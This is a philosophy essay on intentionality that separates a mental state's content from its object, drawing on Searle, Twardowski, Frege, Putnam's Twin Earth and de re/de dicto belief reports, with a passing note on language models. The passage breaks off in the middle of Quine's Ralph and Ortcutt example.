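# What a Representation Says and What It Is About: The 'That' and 'Of' Distinction in Minds and Machines

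## Searle's three questions about a mental state

Intentionality is the property of being of, about or directed at something. A belief about a bridge has it, and so does a fear of snakes. The word comes from the Latin *intentio*, and Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the last quarter of the nineteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*. An intention to act is just one of many states that have intentionality, and the American philosopher John Searle capitalized the technical term to avoid confusion between the two.

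Searle starts with three questions we can ask about any belief, wish or fear. People now have a reason to ask them about machines too, because a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a text) produces the same kind of sentences people use to state their beliefs. We can ask what those sentences say, what they are about, and whether they have that meaning in their own right or only because people read them that way.

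In *The nature of Intentional states*, the opening chapter of *Intentionality*, Searle (1983) starts with what a speaker must add after naming a mental state. A belief "must be a belief that such and such is the case". A fear must be a fear of something, or a fear that something will occur. A desire is a desire to do something or that something should happen, and an intention is always an intention to do something. Some nervousness, elation and anxiety are not directed at anything, and Searle treats the grammar of reports about mental states as a clue to which states are.

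The test Searle draws from this appears in *Intentionality and Perception* (Jafarov, 2019), a dissertation on his philosophy. If a state S has intentionality, there must be an answer to questions such as "What is S about? What is S of? What is it an S that?" Someone who says he has a belief can be asked what he believes, and he cannot reply that he just has a belief without believing anything in particular.

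Searle asks for an answer to "such questions as" these, which is weaker than asking for an answer to each. The first two are hard to tell apart because both are answered by identifying the thing the state concerns, even though in English we speak of beliefs *about* things and fears *of* things. Jafarov treats them as one criterion. The "that" question is answered with a whole clause.

### Four cases

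If a driver believes that the bridge is closed, her belief is about the bridge, which is a physical object. The content of her belief is that the bridge is closed, and that content is true or false, unlike the bridge itself.

She also wants the bridge to be open by Monday. English expresses this desire with an infinitive, but "she desires that the bridge should be open by Monday" means the same thing. The desire is again about the bridge, but what follows "that" has changed.

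Suppose a car passenger is afraid of snakes. The question "Afraid of what?" has an immediate answer, but "Afraid that what?" has no obvious one. He may fear that a snake will bite him or that there is one under the seat, or his fear may not be so definite. In his opening, Searle allows a fear to be *of* something or *that* something will occur, so one answer is enough for it to pass his test.

Now suppose the driver wakes at four in the morning feeling anxious, but not about the bridge or anything else. Searle holds that the questions may then have no answer. One objection is that they do, because she is having an experience *of* anxiety. He replies that this is a different sense of "of". Her experience of anxiety is the anxiety itself, whereas the passenger's fear of snakes is distinct from the snakes. For Searle, intentionality requires a difference between a state and what it is directed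 at.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *intentionality as the mark of the mental* contains another reply, that a person who is anxious about nothing in particular is still in a state directed at herself. This is weak on its own, because her belief about the bridge is also hers and nobody concludes that it is about her. The reply also needs the claim that anxiety presents its owner in some way, perhaps as under threat. If that claim is right, "What is it about?" has an answer and the anxiety passes Searle's test. Either way, the dispute is about how to classify one awkward state and does not refute the test.

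### Attitude, content and object

The *attitude* is how someone holds a content, such as by believing, wanting or supposing it. Searle calls this the psychological mode. The *content* is how the mental state presents things. For a belief, it is whatever follows "believes that". A *proposition* is a content that can be true or false. The *object* is the thing, kind or state of affairs that the mental state is of or about.

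A theory needs all of these because each can vary while others stay the same, as Jafarov shows with a laptop. He can believe, desire or imagine that his laptop is on the table, taking different attitudes to the same content. He can also think that his laptop is on the table and think that his lovely gadget is on the table. These are two different thoughts about the same object, since the gadget is the laptop.

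Searle writes the structure as S(r), where S is the attitude and r the "representative content". The driver's two states come out as

Believes(the bridge is closed)

Wants(the bridge is open by Monday)

Searle took the pattern from his earlier work on speech acts, the things people do in speaking, such as stating, ordering and promising. He wrote these as F(p), a force F applied to a propositional content p. Baumgartner and Klawitter compare the two schemes in *Intentionality of perception*. A statement that p expresses a belief that p, an order expresses a desire, and a promise expresses an intention, each with the same content as the speech act. Searle uses speech acts to explain mental states, but he thinks that speech acts get their power to represent from the minds of the speakers. Replacing p with r also allows for contents that are less than a whole proposition, as the content of a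 fear of snakes seems to be.

The formula deliberately has no letter for the object. For Searle, the content picks out the object, if there is one, and that object is an ordinary thing in the world. If Bill admires President Carter, the object of his admiration is Carter himself, not a stand-in. If someone believes that the present King of France is bald, nothing fits the referring part of the content, so the belief has an attitude and a content but no object.

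Searle's test requires answers to questions like "What is S about?", which is awkward when the object of a mental state doesn't exist. The Spanish explorer Ponce de León wanted to find the Fountain of Youth. There was no such fountain, but it seems wrong to say that his desire was about nothing. In *A Neo-Searlean Theory of Intentionality*, Georgalis (2022) defends Searle by arguing that the content specifies what the object would be if there were one, and that this is enough to distinguish a thought about Zeus from a thought about Pegasus. He also argues that "What is it about?" has both a subjective and an objective reading, and that Searle relies on this ambiguity without admitting it. The distinction is useful because it lets us say that Ponce de León had the Fountain of Youth in mind even though his desire concerned no actual thing in the world.

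The word "about" is loose in a second way, since what a belief is about can be a thing or a state of affairs. Searle (1990), in *Intentionality and its Place in Nature*, gives the example of Robert, who believes that Ronald Reagan is President. Searle describes the belief as directed at both Reagan and the state of affairs that Reagan is President, but calls only Reagan its intentional object. Georgalis notes that elsewhere Searle uses "object" to include states of affairs as well. Both usages are legitimate, but the narrow one is more useful for telling the questions apart. If the object of Robert's belief is Reagan's being President, the answer to "about what?" repeats the answer to "that what?" almost word for word.

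### What would satisfy a state

On Searle's account, a mental state's content determines its *conditions of satisfaction*, meaning what must be the case for a belief to be true, a desire fulfilled or an intention carried out. He wanted one term for all three because, of the three, only a belief can be true. Someone may believe that he will go to the movies tonight, or want to go, or intend to go. His going makes the belief true and fulfils the desire, but it carries out the intention only if he goes because he meant to.

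The phrase "conditions of satisfaction" has two senses, as Searle concedes. It can mean the requirement that a state sets, or the thing in the world that meets the requirement. Searle thinks the ambiguity is harmless, while Jafarov thinks it damages the theory. Either way, the two senses need to be kept apart. Suppose the bridge is open. The driver's belief still has conditions of satisfaction in the first sense, because it requires the bridge to be closed. It has none in the second sense, because nothing meets that requirement. Her belief is false, but it is still about an object, the bridge, whereas the belief about the King of France has no object.

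The attitude itself contributes the *direction of fit*. Searle took the idea from a story by the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if the shopper has butter on his list and buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and crossing out "butter" would not correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

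Beliefs, like the detective's list, have a mind-to-world direction of fit. A belief has to match the world, and when it doesn't, the believer fixes the mismatch by changing the belief. Desires and intentions, like the shopper's list, have a world-to-mind direction of fit. The world has to match them, so a person can't fix an unfulfilled desire by declaring that it was mistaken.

Other states fit neither pattern. Someone who is sorry for having stepped on your foot takes it for granted that he did so, and his sorrow neither reports the fact nor requires the world to change. Searle calls this the null direction and tries to explain it through the two main ones. He writes

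Sorry(p) → Bel(p) & Des(~p)

which reads: whoever is sorry that p believes that p and desires that not-p. He offers the hypothesis that every state with intentionality contains a belief or a desire or both.

This probably does not cover every mental state. The philosopher J. David Velleman points to assumptions made purely for the sake of argument, which need not fit the world and do not require the world to fit them. Jafarov adds cases of imagining that contain no belief. G. F. Schueler raises a smaller difficulty about hope. A person who knows that today is Sunday cannot hope that tomorrow is not Monday, so hope has a belief-like side that the world-to-mind label leaves out. Jafarov reasonably answers that this side belongs to the belief on which the hope rests.

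The serious objection comes from assumptions, and it limits the theory more than it limits the questions. We can say what an assumption is about and what it is an assumption that, even though a person can assume something without taking it to be true. A mental state can therefore have a content and an object without being answerable to the facts in the way a belief is.

### The proposition is not what the belief is about

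Many philosophers describe believing as a relation between a person and a proposition, a view Georgalis calls arguably the orthodox one. On this view, if Amanda believes that Brentano discussed intentionality, her believing relates her to the proposition that he did. It is then easy to call that proposition the object of her belief.

In Baumgartner and Klawitter's summary, Searle finds it misleading to treat a belief as a two-term relation between a believer and a proposition, because the proposition is the belief's content, not its object. The driver's belief that the bridge is closed is about the bridge, not about a proposition, and she may never have heard of propositions. People do sometimes have beliefs about propositions. If a policeman thinks that what the driver believes is false, the object of his belief is the proposition that the bridge is closed, and its content is that this proposition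 is false. If propositions were the objects of all beliefs, we could not distinguish his kind of belief from hers.

The relational picture explains how two people can believe the same thing. But Searle can explain this too, without giving up any of his account, by saying that they share a content. The confusion probably arises partly from the noun "belief", which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, can denote a person's state or the content of that state. It denotes the state when we say that someone has held a belief for years, and the content when we say that one person's belief contradicts another's.

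In 1874 Brentano wrote that every mental phenomenon shows "reference to a content, direction toward an object". He used the two phrases as if they were interchangeable, and readers still disagree over whether he meant one idea or two. In the same passage he proposed what philosophers now call Brentano's thesis, that all mental states have intentionality and nothing else does. Searle's example of undirected anxiety is a counterexample to the first half. Brentano's student Kazimierz Twardowski separated the mental act, its content and its object in his 1894 book, *On the Content and Object of Presentations*, and his arguments for separating content from object still underlie the modern distinction. The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong adopted both the distinction and Twardowski's claim that many objects of thought do not exist. Searle keeps the distinction but does not posit nonexistent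 objects.

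## How content and object come apart

English has separate questions for what someone believes and what the belief is about, but this does not prove that the questions pick out two separate things. In *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, Bourget and Mendelovici do not assume that content and object are distinct, because they say the distinction is not obvious before we start theorizing. Their dialogue opens with a simpler proposal, the "Naive View", on which a fan's thought about Justin Bieber is a relation between the fan and Bieber himself, and Bieber is all or part of the thought's content. If every thought worked like that, we might not need separate notions of content and object.

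Arguments for distinguishing content from object rely on three kinds of case: thoughts that share an object but differ in content, thoughts that have content but no object, and thinkers who are internally alike but think about different things.

### One object, two contents

Twardowski's example is Salzburg, which someone can think of as the Roman town of Juvavum or as the birthplace of Mozart. He calls these two thoughts "interchangeable presentations", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski*. He took the term "presentation" from Brentano. It means the act of having something before the mind, and judging or loving that thing depends on this act.

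1. Roman Juvavum and the birthplace of Mozart are the same city.
2. So a presentation of Juvavum and a presentation of Mozart's birthplace have the same object.
3. The two presentations differ in how they present the city. A historian of Rome who had never heard of Mozart could have one and not the other.
4. They are mental acts of the same kind.
5. So something other than the object and the kind of act makes them different, and this is their content.

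For Twardowski, the object is what a presentation presents, and the content is that through which it presents the object. Tienson, in *Kasimir Twardowski on the content of presentations*, defines content more precisely as what makes a presentation present a certain object and no other. When someone thinks of Salzburg, the content exists in their mind and lasts only as long as the act of thinking, whereas the city exists outside their mind and outlasts the act.

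Twardowski also explained why people confuse content with object. A painter who paints a landscape also paints a picture, so we can call both "painted", even though they are different things. "Presented" has the same double use, since we can say that a presentation presents its content and that it presents its object.

Commentators disagree about whether Twardowski thought the mind is directed at a presentation's content or its object. Michon says it is the content in *Twardowski on Content and Meaning*, while according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it is the object. The Salzburg argument supports the encyclopedia's reading. If the two presentations of Salzburg were directed at their contents, they would have different targets, and there would be no reason to call them interchangeable.

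The German logician Gottlob Frege published a related argument in 1892, two years before Twardowski's book. The evening star and the morning star are both the planet Venus, but the Greeks called the first Hesperus and the second Phosphorus and thought they were two heavenly bodies.

1. Hesperus is Phosphorus.
2. A rational person who does not know this can believe that Hesperus appears in the evening and deny that Phosphorus does.
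3. If the content of a belief were just the planet and what the person believes about it, she would be affirming and denying the very same thing.
4. A rational person with both thoughts in front of her does not do that.
5. So the contents of her two beliefs differ, although both are about Venus.

Frege called the extra ingredient *sense*, the "mode of presentation" of a thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the usual reading, on which the sense of "Hesperus" might be "the star that appears in the evening". Frege's argument improves on the Salzburg one because it includes a test. Two thoughts have different contents if a reasonable person could accept one and reject the other.

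Twardowski and Frege disagreed about what a content is. Twardowski thought it was a mental item belonging to one person, so if you and I both think of Salzburg as Mozart's birthplace, we have two contents that are alike. Frege thought it was an abstract thing that we can both grasp. The arguments above work on either view, since they assume only that contents can differ while the object does not.

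Woodling would deny that the Greek's two thoughts share an object. In *The Indispensability and Irreducibility of Intentional Objects*, he holds that the object of a thought is whatever the thinker takes the thought to be about. Someone who takes the Morning Star and the Evening Star to be two things has thoughts with two objects, even though both thoughts *refer* to Venus. Once she learns that they are the same planet, her thoughts have the same object.

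This does little damage to Frege, who can say "referent" where others say "object". Woodling needs a distinction like Frege's anyway, because on his account someone who thinks of Barack Obama both as a former community organizer and as a president has one object and two ways of thinking of it. His proposal also has the odd result that a discovery in astronomy can change what a person's thoughts are about, even though the person doesn't know about the discovery and nothing in the sky has changed.

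### A content and no object

Ponce de León's desire to find the Fountain of Youth gives a second argument.

1. He wanted to find the Fountain of Youth.
2. His desire had a definite content. It was a different desire from wanting to find, say, a lost brother, and we can say what would have fulfilled it.
3. There is no Fountain of Youth and there never was.
4. Nothing can be the object of a mental state unless it exists at some time.
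5. So a mental state can have a content and no object.

The Naive View has trouble here because it explains what a thought represents only by its object. Its defender could say that the explorer's desire represented nothing, but then thoughts about Santa Claus and thoughts about Pegasus would not differ in what they represent. Bourget and Mendelovici call this the "inventory problem", in that the world does not contain enough things to account for everything we can represent.

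Ponce de León's desire wasn't about his idea of the Fountain, even though the idea existed and the Fountain didn't. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, show why. Suppose I want a two-ton diamond. What I want can't be the idea of a two-ton diamond, because I already have that. Similarly, we can all believe that people have had an idea of Poseidon without believing in Poseidon. And when the object does exist, nobody is inclined to say that a thought about it is really about an idea. My belief that London is crowded is about London.

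Brentano's students met the same problem in his theory of judgment. He held that to judge that something does not exist is to reject an object that a presentation supplies. For example, I might reject the aether, the substance that physicists once thought filled space. If the object I reject is an item in my mind, then I am wrong to reject it, because it exists. If it is a substance outside my mind, there seems to be nothing for me to reject. Twardowski's distinction allows the answer that the content exists in my mind when I deny the aether, but I reject the object.

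Twardowski, however, rejected the fourth premise. He thought that every presentation has an object, but that some of these objects do not exist or even could not exist. According to Michon, this is why Twardowski wrote of "so-called" objectless presentations.

Searle accepts both the premise and the conclusion. He adds that "about" has two senses. In one, a belief that the King of France is bald is about the King of France even if no such person exists. In the other, a belief can be about someone only if that person exists, so this belief is about nothing, since France has no king.

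The philosopher Tim Crane agrees with Twardowski that every intentional mental state has an object, which need not exist. Gorman (2006), in *Talking About Intentional Objects*, finds three reasons for this in Crane's work. First, if some states had no object, Crane would not know how to explain what makes them intentional. Second, a thought about Zeus differs from a thought about Pegasus, and the obvious difference is in their objects. Third, thoughts with different contents can be about the same thing, and we need the notion of an object to say what they have in common.

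To avoid positing unreal fountains and horses, Crane distinguishes two uses of the word "object". A *substantial* notion of an object specifies what sort of thing it is, as "physical object" does, while a *schematic* notion does not. "Object of attention" is schematic, because someone can attend to a leaf, the redness of a shirt or a political crisis, and these have nothing in common except that someone is attending to them. "Object of thought" is schematic in the same way, so calling the Fountain of Youth the object of a desire does not imply that it belongs to some peculiar class of entities.

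Gorman agrees that there is no such class, but thinks Crane has only told us what intentional objects are not. In Gorman's example, Sophie lies to Teresa that she has a dog, and Teresa believes her. The comparison with attention helps when there is something to attend to. A boat is a substantial object, and it takes on the role of an object of attention when someone looks at it. But there is no dog to take on the role of the object of Teresa's thought. Gorman thinks Crane still needs to explain how a role that nothing fills can make a thought about something.

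Gorman's solution is to reinterpret talk of objects. He takes "Sophie's dog is the object of Teresa's thought" to be a statement about Teresa's thought rather than about a dog. It means that the thought's truth conditions include the existence, or the nonexistence, of a dog belonging to Sophie. Teresa's thought that the dog is small is true only if Sophie has a dog, and her later thought that it does not exist is true only if Sophie has none. He compares "the average girl in the seventh grade is over five feet tall", which is about the heights of all the girls in the class, though someone ignorant of arithmetic might take it to be about a particular girl.

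Some states, such as liking Sophie's dog, have no truth-conditions. Gorman says that these presuppose a state that does, such as believing that the dog exists. With that amendment, his account meets all of Crane's requirements. Every such state has an "object" in the reinterpreted sense, thoughts about Zeus and Pegasus require different things to exist, and two thoughts about Salzburg require the same city to exist.

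I doubt Gorman's formula is quite right. Suppose Teresa thinks that either Sophie's dog exists or Sophie is a liar. Her thought seems to be about the dog, among other things, but it can be true whether or not there is a dog. Gorman would do better to say that the object is whatever the truth-conditions *concern*, but then he has to explain "concern", which looks a lot like "about". The general strategy may survive this, but it is harder to see how Gorman can replace the notion of an object with something clearer, as he promised.

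Woodling defends Crane differently. He reads Gorman as assuming that we can't understand a particular object of thought without first understanding a real thing that corresponds to it, and he denies this. If someone convinces me that Obama has a twin brother, I can think about the twin even if he doesn't exist. We understand what this involves because we know what it is like to take a thought to be about something.

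He then argues that Gorman has the order of explanation backwards. Woodling imagines having the oil changed in his car. The manager says that his best mechanic is doing the work, although really machines do it all. On the way home Woodling finds a pair of sunglasses on the seat and believes that the shop's best mechanic left them there. Now suppose that you have a film of everything that happened. You could not tell from the film whether his belief is true if and only if

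- one of the mechanics left the sunglasses,
- someone who doesn't work at the shop left them, or
- the manager left them.

None of these is right. You can't work out the right truth-conditions without knowing whom he takes his thought to be about, so you have to identify the object first.

The film shows that behaviour does not settle what someone believes. This may not count against Gorman or Searle, because neither proposes to infer truth-conditions from behaviour. For both, the conditions belong to the thinker's own state and reflect how he sees things. Woodling says that to describe the object of a thought is to describe at least part of its content. If so, what he calls the object is very close to what Searle calls the part of the content that refers, and much of their disagreement is about how to use the word "object".

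On Woodling's account, a thinker can misdescribe the object of his thought, as when a mechanic asks for an Allen wrench but means an adjustable one. But he can't be wrong about what he takes the thought to be about, and this settles what it *is* about. That is plausible for the imaginary mechanic, but much less so when a thinker could mistake one real thing for another.

### Alike inside, different objects

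In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam described a distant planet, Twin Earth, which looks to its inhabitants just as Earth looks to us. Its rivers and taps contain a clear drinkable liquid that people there call "water". The liquid's chemical composition, which Putnam abbreviated as XYZ, is different from H₂O.

1. A person on Earth who knows no chemistry and her counterpart on Twin Earth may have the same experiences and give the same description of what they call "water". Suppose they are alike inside in every way that matters to their thoughts.
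2. When the person on Earth thinks about what she calls "water", she is thinking about H₂O. Her counterpart is thinking about XYZ.
3. So what goes on inside a thinker does not by itself settle what she is thinking about.

Searle holds that when a thought has an object, its content determines which object that is. If he is right about this, the counterparts' thoughts also differ in content, and Putnam's supporters conclude that content depends on what is outside the head. Philosophers call this "wide" content. The alternative is to use the word "content" only for what the counterparts share, which is called "narrow" content. Narrow content is in the head, but it doesn't determine the object. Both options are forms of *externalism*, the view that content or object depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history.

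The second premise is the one most open to question, because both people might be thinking about clear drinkable liquid in general, in which case H₂O and XYZ would both count. One answer is that ordinary thinkers seem to be thinking about the stuff around them, whatever it turns out to be. If a traveller handed the person on Earth a glass of XYZ and she called it water, a chemist could tell her that she had made a mistake, and she would probably accept the correction. If her thought had been about any clear drinkable liquid, she would not have been mistaken.

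The argument targeted the *descriptive* account of reference, which goes back to Frege and the English philosopher Bertrand Russell. On this account, I think about a thing by having in mind a description that fits only that thing. This clearly improves on the older idea that thoughts work like pictures. A picture of Mahatma Gandhi also resembles everyone who looks like him, but "the Indian nationalist leader assassinated on 30 January 1948" fits only one man.

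According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a description can fail to pick out what a person is thinking about when the person knows too little about it or believes something false about it. Twin Earth is a case of knowing too little. An example of false belief is that many people think tomatoes are vegetables rather than fruit. They would describe tomatoes that way, but they are still thinking about tomatoes.

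The American philosopher Saul Kripke further objected that the name "Hesperus" and the description "the brightest object in the evening sky" behave differently when we consider how things might have been. Hesperus might have drifted into another orbit, or a belt of asteroids might have hidden it, so it might never have fit that description. But it could not have failed to be Hesperus, so the name can't just be short for the description.

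Kripke and Putnam proposed a *causal* account instead. On this account, my concept of water is about water because water caused me to have it, or because I am causally connected to water when I use it. The person on Twin Earth is connected to XYZ, and a person with false beliefs about tomatoes is still connected to tomatoes.

A representation can also be connected to its object through other people. In Kripke's example, someone who has picked up the name "Feynman" and can say only that he was a physicist still refers to Feynman, because the name reached him through a chain of speakers that goes back to Feynman himself. Tyler Burge went further and argued that a community's usage helps to determine content. In his example, a patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. Doctors use "arthritis" only for an ailment of the joints, so he has a false belief about arthritis. If he had had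 the same bodily history but had grown up among people who used the word for a wider range of ailments, he would have had a different belief, and it might have been true.

The causal account has trouble with cases that the descriptive account handles well. Venus caused both the Greeks' concept of Hesperus and their concept of Phosphorus. If only the cause mattered, the two concepts would be the same, and we could not explain how a reasonable person failed to see that they picked out the same planet. The Fountain of Youth is a harder case for the causal account, because no fountain caused anyone to think about it.

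A thought can also have many causes. When I look at a wineglass and think about it, they include the glass, the light a metre from my eye, the pattern on my retina and the activity of my nerves. The philosopher Galen Strawson, whom Woodling quotes, asks what makes it a thought about the glass rather than about one of the other causes. His answer combines the causal setting with what I take myself to be thinking about, so he does not think causes alone are enough.

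### Searle's answer to Twin Earth

Searle tries to get the benefits of the causal account without externalism. He grants that a checklist such as "clear, colourless, tasteless liquid" does not define water, but a description can do more than list qualities. Man Without Qualities' *Searle on externalism* (2012), a blog post that appears to reproduce Searle's own words, defines water as any substance that is the "same liquid" as "whatever is causing this visual experience".

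On Searle's account, when the person on Earth looks at a glass, her thought is about the liquid that is causing *this* experience. Her counterpart on the other planet has a thought of the same form, but his "this experience" refers to his own experience. H₂O causes hers and XYZ causes his, so their thoughts are about different liquids, and Searle can explain this without making anything outside their heads part of the content. Similarly, if two people each think "I am hungry", their thoughts have the same form, but one can be true and the other false, and explaining this requires no new theory of meaning.

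Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, tests this answer on an example of Burge's. You see a man approaching in a swirling fog and believe of him that he is wearing a red cap. You can't see him well enough to describe him in a way that would set him apart from everybody else. Burge counts this as a *singular thought*, a thought about one particular thing that does not depend only on the thing's fitting a description. Searle gives its content roughly as

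A man there is causing my experience, and he is wearing a red cap.

Kissine contrasts this with

A man there who is wearing a red cap is causing my experience.

The second version must be wrong because it uses the cap to help pick out the man, and you could be mistaken about the cap and still be thinking about him. But Kissine, following David Armstrong, argues that the first version makes the belief's truth depend on a private experience when it should depend on a fact in the world.

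This seems too quick. The first version is true only if there is a man out there wearing a red cap. Your experience is part of that condition only to specify which man it has to be.

Kissine has a better objection elsewhere in the paper. This man could be approaching through the fog even if nobody were there to see him. A content that includes "causing my experience" seems to rule this out, since without you he would have no experience to cause. One way to avoid this is to add the word "actual". We use your actual experience to pick out the man, then ask what he would be doing if you had stayed at home. Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone proposed this kind of repair for descriptions in general, and I think it works here.

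Searle's view is harder to defend when the speaker has had no experience of the thing at all. Searle allows for "parasitic" uses of names, in which someone who knows almost nothing about Feynman, for example, can refer to him by relying on people who know more. But Georgalis, who is broadly on Searle's side, notes that the descriptions that pick out Feynman are then not in the speaker's mind. This is hard to reconcile with Searle's claim, in the same book, that reference succeeds only because the object satisfies the content "in the mind of the speaker".

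Searle could say that the speaker does have a suitable content in mind, namely "the man whom the people I got this name from call 'Feynman'". But two speakers who are alike inside could have got the name from different groups of people who use it for different men, and the speakers would then refer to different men. The content in each speaker's head gives a way to find the object, but facts about other people determine which man that is.

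The ambiguity in "conditions of satisfaction", which Searle thought harmless, causes some trouble here. In the passage on the blog, he defines internalism as the view that the resources of the mind are enough to fix these conditions. Twin Earth does not refute this view if the conditions are the *requirement* that a thought sets, such as being the liquid that causes this experience. But the view is wrong if they are the *thing that meets the requirement*, because H₂O meets it on Earth and XYZ meets it on Twin Earth. Putnam's argument shows that the object depends on the thinker's surroundings, and Searle's own account of the case implies the same. Searle and Putnam still disagree about whether a content inside the head always sets the requirement.

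David Chalmers and others have developed two-dimensional accounts, which try to keep both parts. On these accounts, a concept has a descriptive side that the thinker can reflect on, but its reference also depends on her environment. Philosophers such as Scott Soames and François Recanati still defend the causal approach. Both sides can accept that a complete description of what is inside a thinker may leave open what she is thinking about, and this is the important result for the distinction between content and object. It matters for machines too, since an exact copy of a program can run in very different surroundings.

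### Two ambiguities in "about"

Some of these disputes are longer because "about" has more than one meaning. The object of Robert's belief that Reagan is President, discussed earlier, may be Reagan or a state of affairs. This ambiguity affects the Fountain of Youth argument. If the object of a belief were always a state of affairs, every false belief would lack an object, because the state of affairs it describes does not obtain. We would lose the distinction between a false belief about a real bridge and a belief about a bridge that does not exist.

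Some answers fall in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist, and takes her belief to be about both Jospin and the property of being a Socialist. Gorman says that the thought that Sophie is taller than Teresa is about both girls. These differences are not a problem as long as we say whether we mean the things a belief concerns or the whole situation that would make it true.

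The second ambiguity is harder to see, and Georgalis has made it the centre of his revision of Searle. He can sincerely say "Up quarks have color" while knowing almost nothing about particle physics, and a physicist can say it too. They have the same thought in the sense that we report what each of them thinks in the same words, but what he has in mind is almost nothing like what the physicist has in mind.

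Georgalis uses the term *thought-token* for what a person is actually thinking on a particular occasion. Many different thought-tokens can go with the same sentence, so the sentence is an unreliable guide to any one of them. He calls the topic of a thought as the thinker conceives it the *minimal content*, and the topic as an informed observer would give it the *objective content*. The content r in Searle's formula S(r) therefore has a subjective version and an objective one, and "What is it about?" can have a different answer for each.

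The quark example supports only part of this. It shows that two people can use the same sentence but understand it differently, not that they are thinking about different things. Georgalis himself says that he and the physicist both intend to speak of up quarks, so this seems to be a case of one object and two contents, like the two thoughts about Salzburg.

Georgalis's other examples do concern the object. Al and Bob see a man in the distance and take him for Jones. Al asks what Jones is doing, and Bob says he is raking leaves. The man is actually Smith. If asked whom they were talking about, Al and Bob would say Jones, but an observer who knew the facts might say Smith. Similarly, Sam says that the orange on the table is small when the thing on the table is a kumquat. Georgalis thinks neither answer is wrong, because which one to give depends on whether we want to know what the speaker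 has in mind or what is prompting him to speak.

This helps with the disagreement between Woodling and Searle. Woodling's "object" is what a thought is about for the thinker, while Searle usually means the thing in the world, if there is one. It also explains why a person on Earth and a person on Twin Earth would both say "water" if asked what they were thinking about, even though we, who know the chemistry, would give a different answer for each.

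But Al seems to have at least two beliefs rather than a single thought with two readings. He believes that Jones is raking leaves, which is about Jones and may well be false. He also believes that the man over there is raking leaves, which is about Smith and true. Georgalis says that the subjective reading has no object because Jones is not in the vicinity, but Jones exists, and people often have beliefs about absent friends. Separating the beliefs gives each an ordinary object and explains Al's behaviour just as well. He may walk over to say hello to Jones because he believes that the man over there *is* Jones, and this third belief is his mistake.

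## 'That' and 'of' in reports of belief

Al mistook Smith for Jones and believed that Jones was raking leaves. To report his belief, we have to choose between Al's way of referring to the man and our own. "Al believes that Jones is raking leaves" is a 'that' report, and the clause after "that" gives the content of his belief. "Al believes of Smith that he is raking leaves" is an 'of' report, which names the man the belief is about, even though Al might never have used that name for him.

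Names behave differently in these two kinds of report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* uses the example of Lois Lane, who admires Superman and works with Clark Kent but doesn't know that they are the same man. "Lois believes that Superman is strong" is true, and "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" seems false. But all we did was replace one name for a man with another name for him. Philosophers call this *substitution failure*. The argument that it really happens is Frege's argument about the morning and evening star, applied to reports:

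1. Lois understands and sincerely accepts "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong".
2. People believe what they sincerely accept and understand.
3. So Lois believes that Superman is strong and that Clark Kent is not strong.
4. If we could always swap the names, she would also believe that Clark Kent is strong, and she would be contradicting herself.
5. But Lois is not irrational. She just doesn't know something about her colleague.
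6. So we can't always swap the names.

Some philosophers reject the conclusion and say that Lois does believe that Clark Kent is strong, even though she would deny it. This view keeps the logic of names simple, but it makes her sincere denial poor evidence of what she believes.

In an 'of' report, replacing a name with another name for the same person keeps the report true. If Lois believes of Superman that he is strong, then she believes of Clark Kent that he is strong, because we are using the name only to tell our audience which man we mean. For the same reason, the man has to exist. Recanati (2000), in *Relational Belief Reports*, gives the example of a three-year-old who believes that Santa Claus will come tonight. This 'that' report can be true even though there is nobody of whom the child believes that he will come tonight.

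English grammar is only a rough guide to the kind of report. Suppose Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics." This is a 'that' report, but "I" is Bob's word and doesn't show how Alice thinks of him, so we could replace it with any other name for Bob. Philosophers therefore also classify reports by how we understand them, as *de re* ("of the thing") or *de dicto* ("of what is said"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, these terms have at least three uses. In the use that matters most here, a report is *de re* if swapping names for the same thing cannot change its truth, and *de dicto* otherwise. *The ‘default de re’ principle for the interpretation of belief utterances* argues that in conversation, 'that' reports are more naturally read as *de re*.

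### Ralph and Ortcutt

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, started the modern debate with an ambiguity. "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean either of these:

∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)

The symbol "∃x" means "there is an x such that". On the upper reading, Ralph suspects someone in particular. On the lower one, he just believes that there are spies, as most of us do. Reports of desire have the same ambiguity. If I say I want a sloop, I may want a particular boat, or I may just want "relief from slooplessness".

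The formula for suspecting someone in particular has an "x" inside the 'that' clause. This is a problem because, as we have just seen, replacing a name there with another name for the same person can change whether the report is true. Quine illustrates the problem with a story. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat under questionable circumstances, and suspects that the man is a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows of a gray-haired man who is a pillar of the community, and remembers seeing him only once, at the beach. They are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt, but Ralph doesn't know this.

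If we say that Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy, we have to say that he believes it while sincerely telling us, "Bernard J. Ortcutt is no spy." To respect his denial, we can instead say that he believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and does not believe that the man seen at the beach is one. But then neither statement can describe a relation between Ralph and Ortcutt, since Ralph would both have and lack the same relation to the same man. Quine concludes that the 'that' clause is *referentially opaque*, meaning that the names inside it do not serve simply to pick out a person. The formula with "x" inside the clause then makes no sense, because its truth would depend on whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy regardless of how anyone describes Ortcutt, and that question has no answer.

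We still want to be able to say that Ralph suspects somebody. Quine's solution is to recognize two relations:

Believes(Ralph, that Ortcutt is a spy)

Believes(Ralph, being a spy, Ortcutt)

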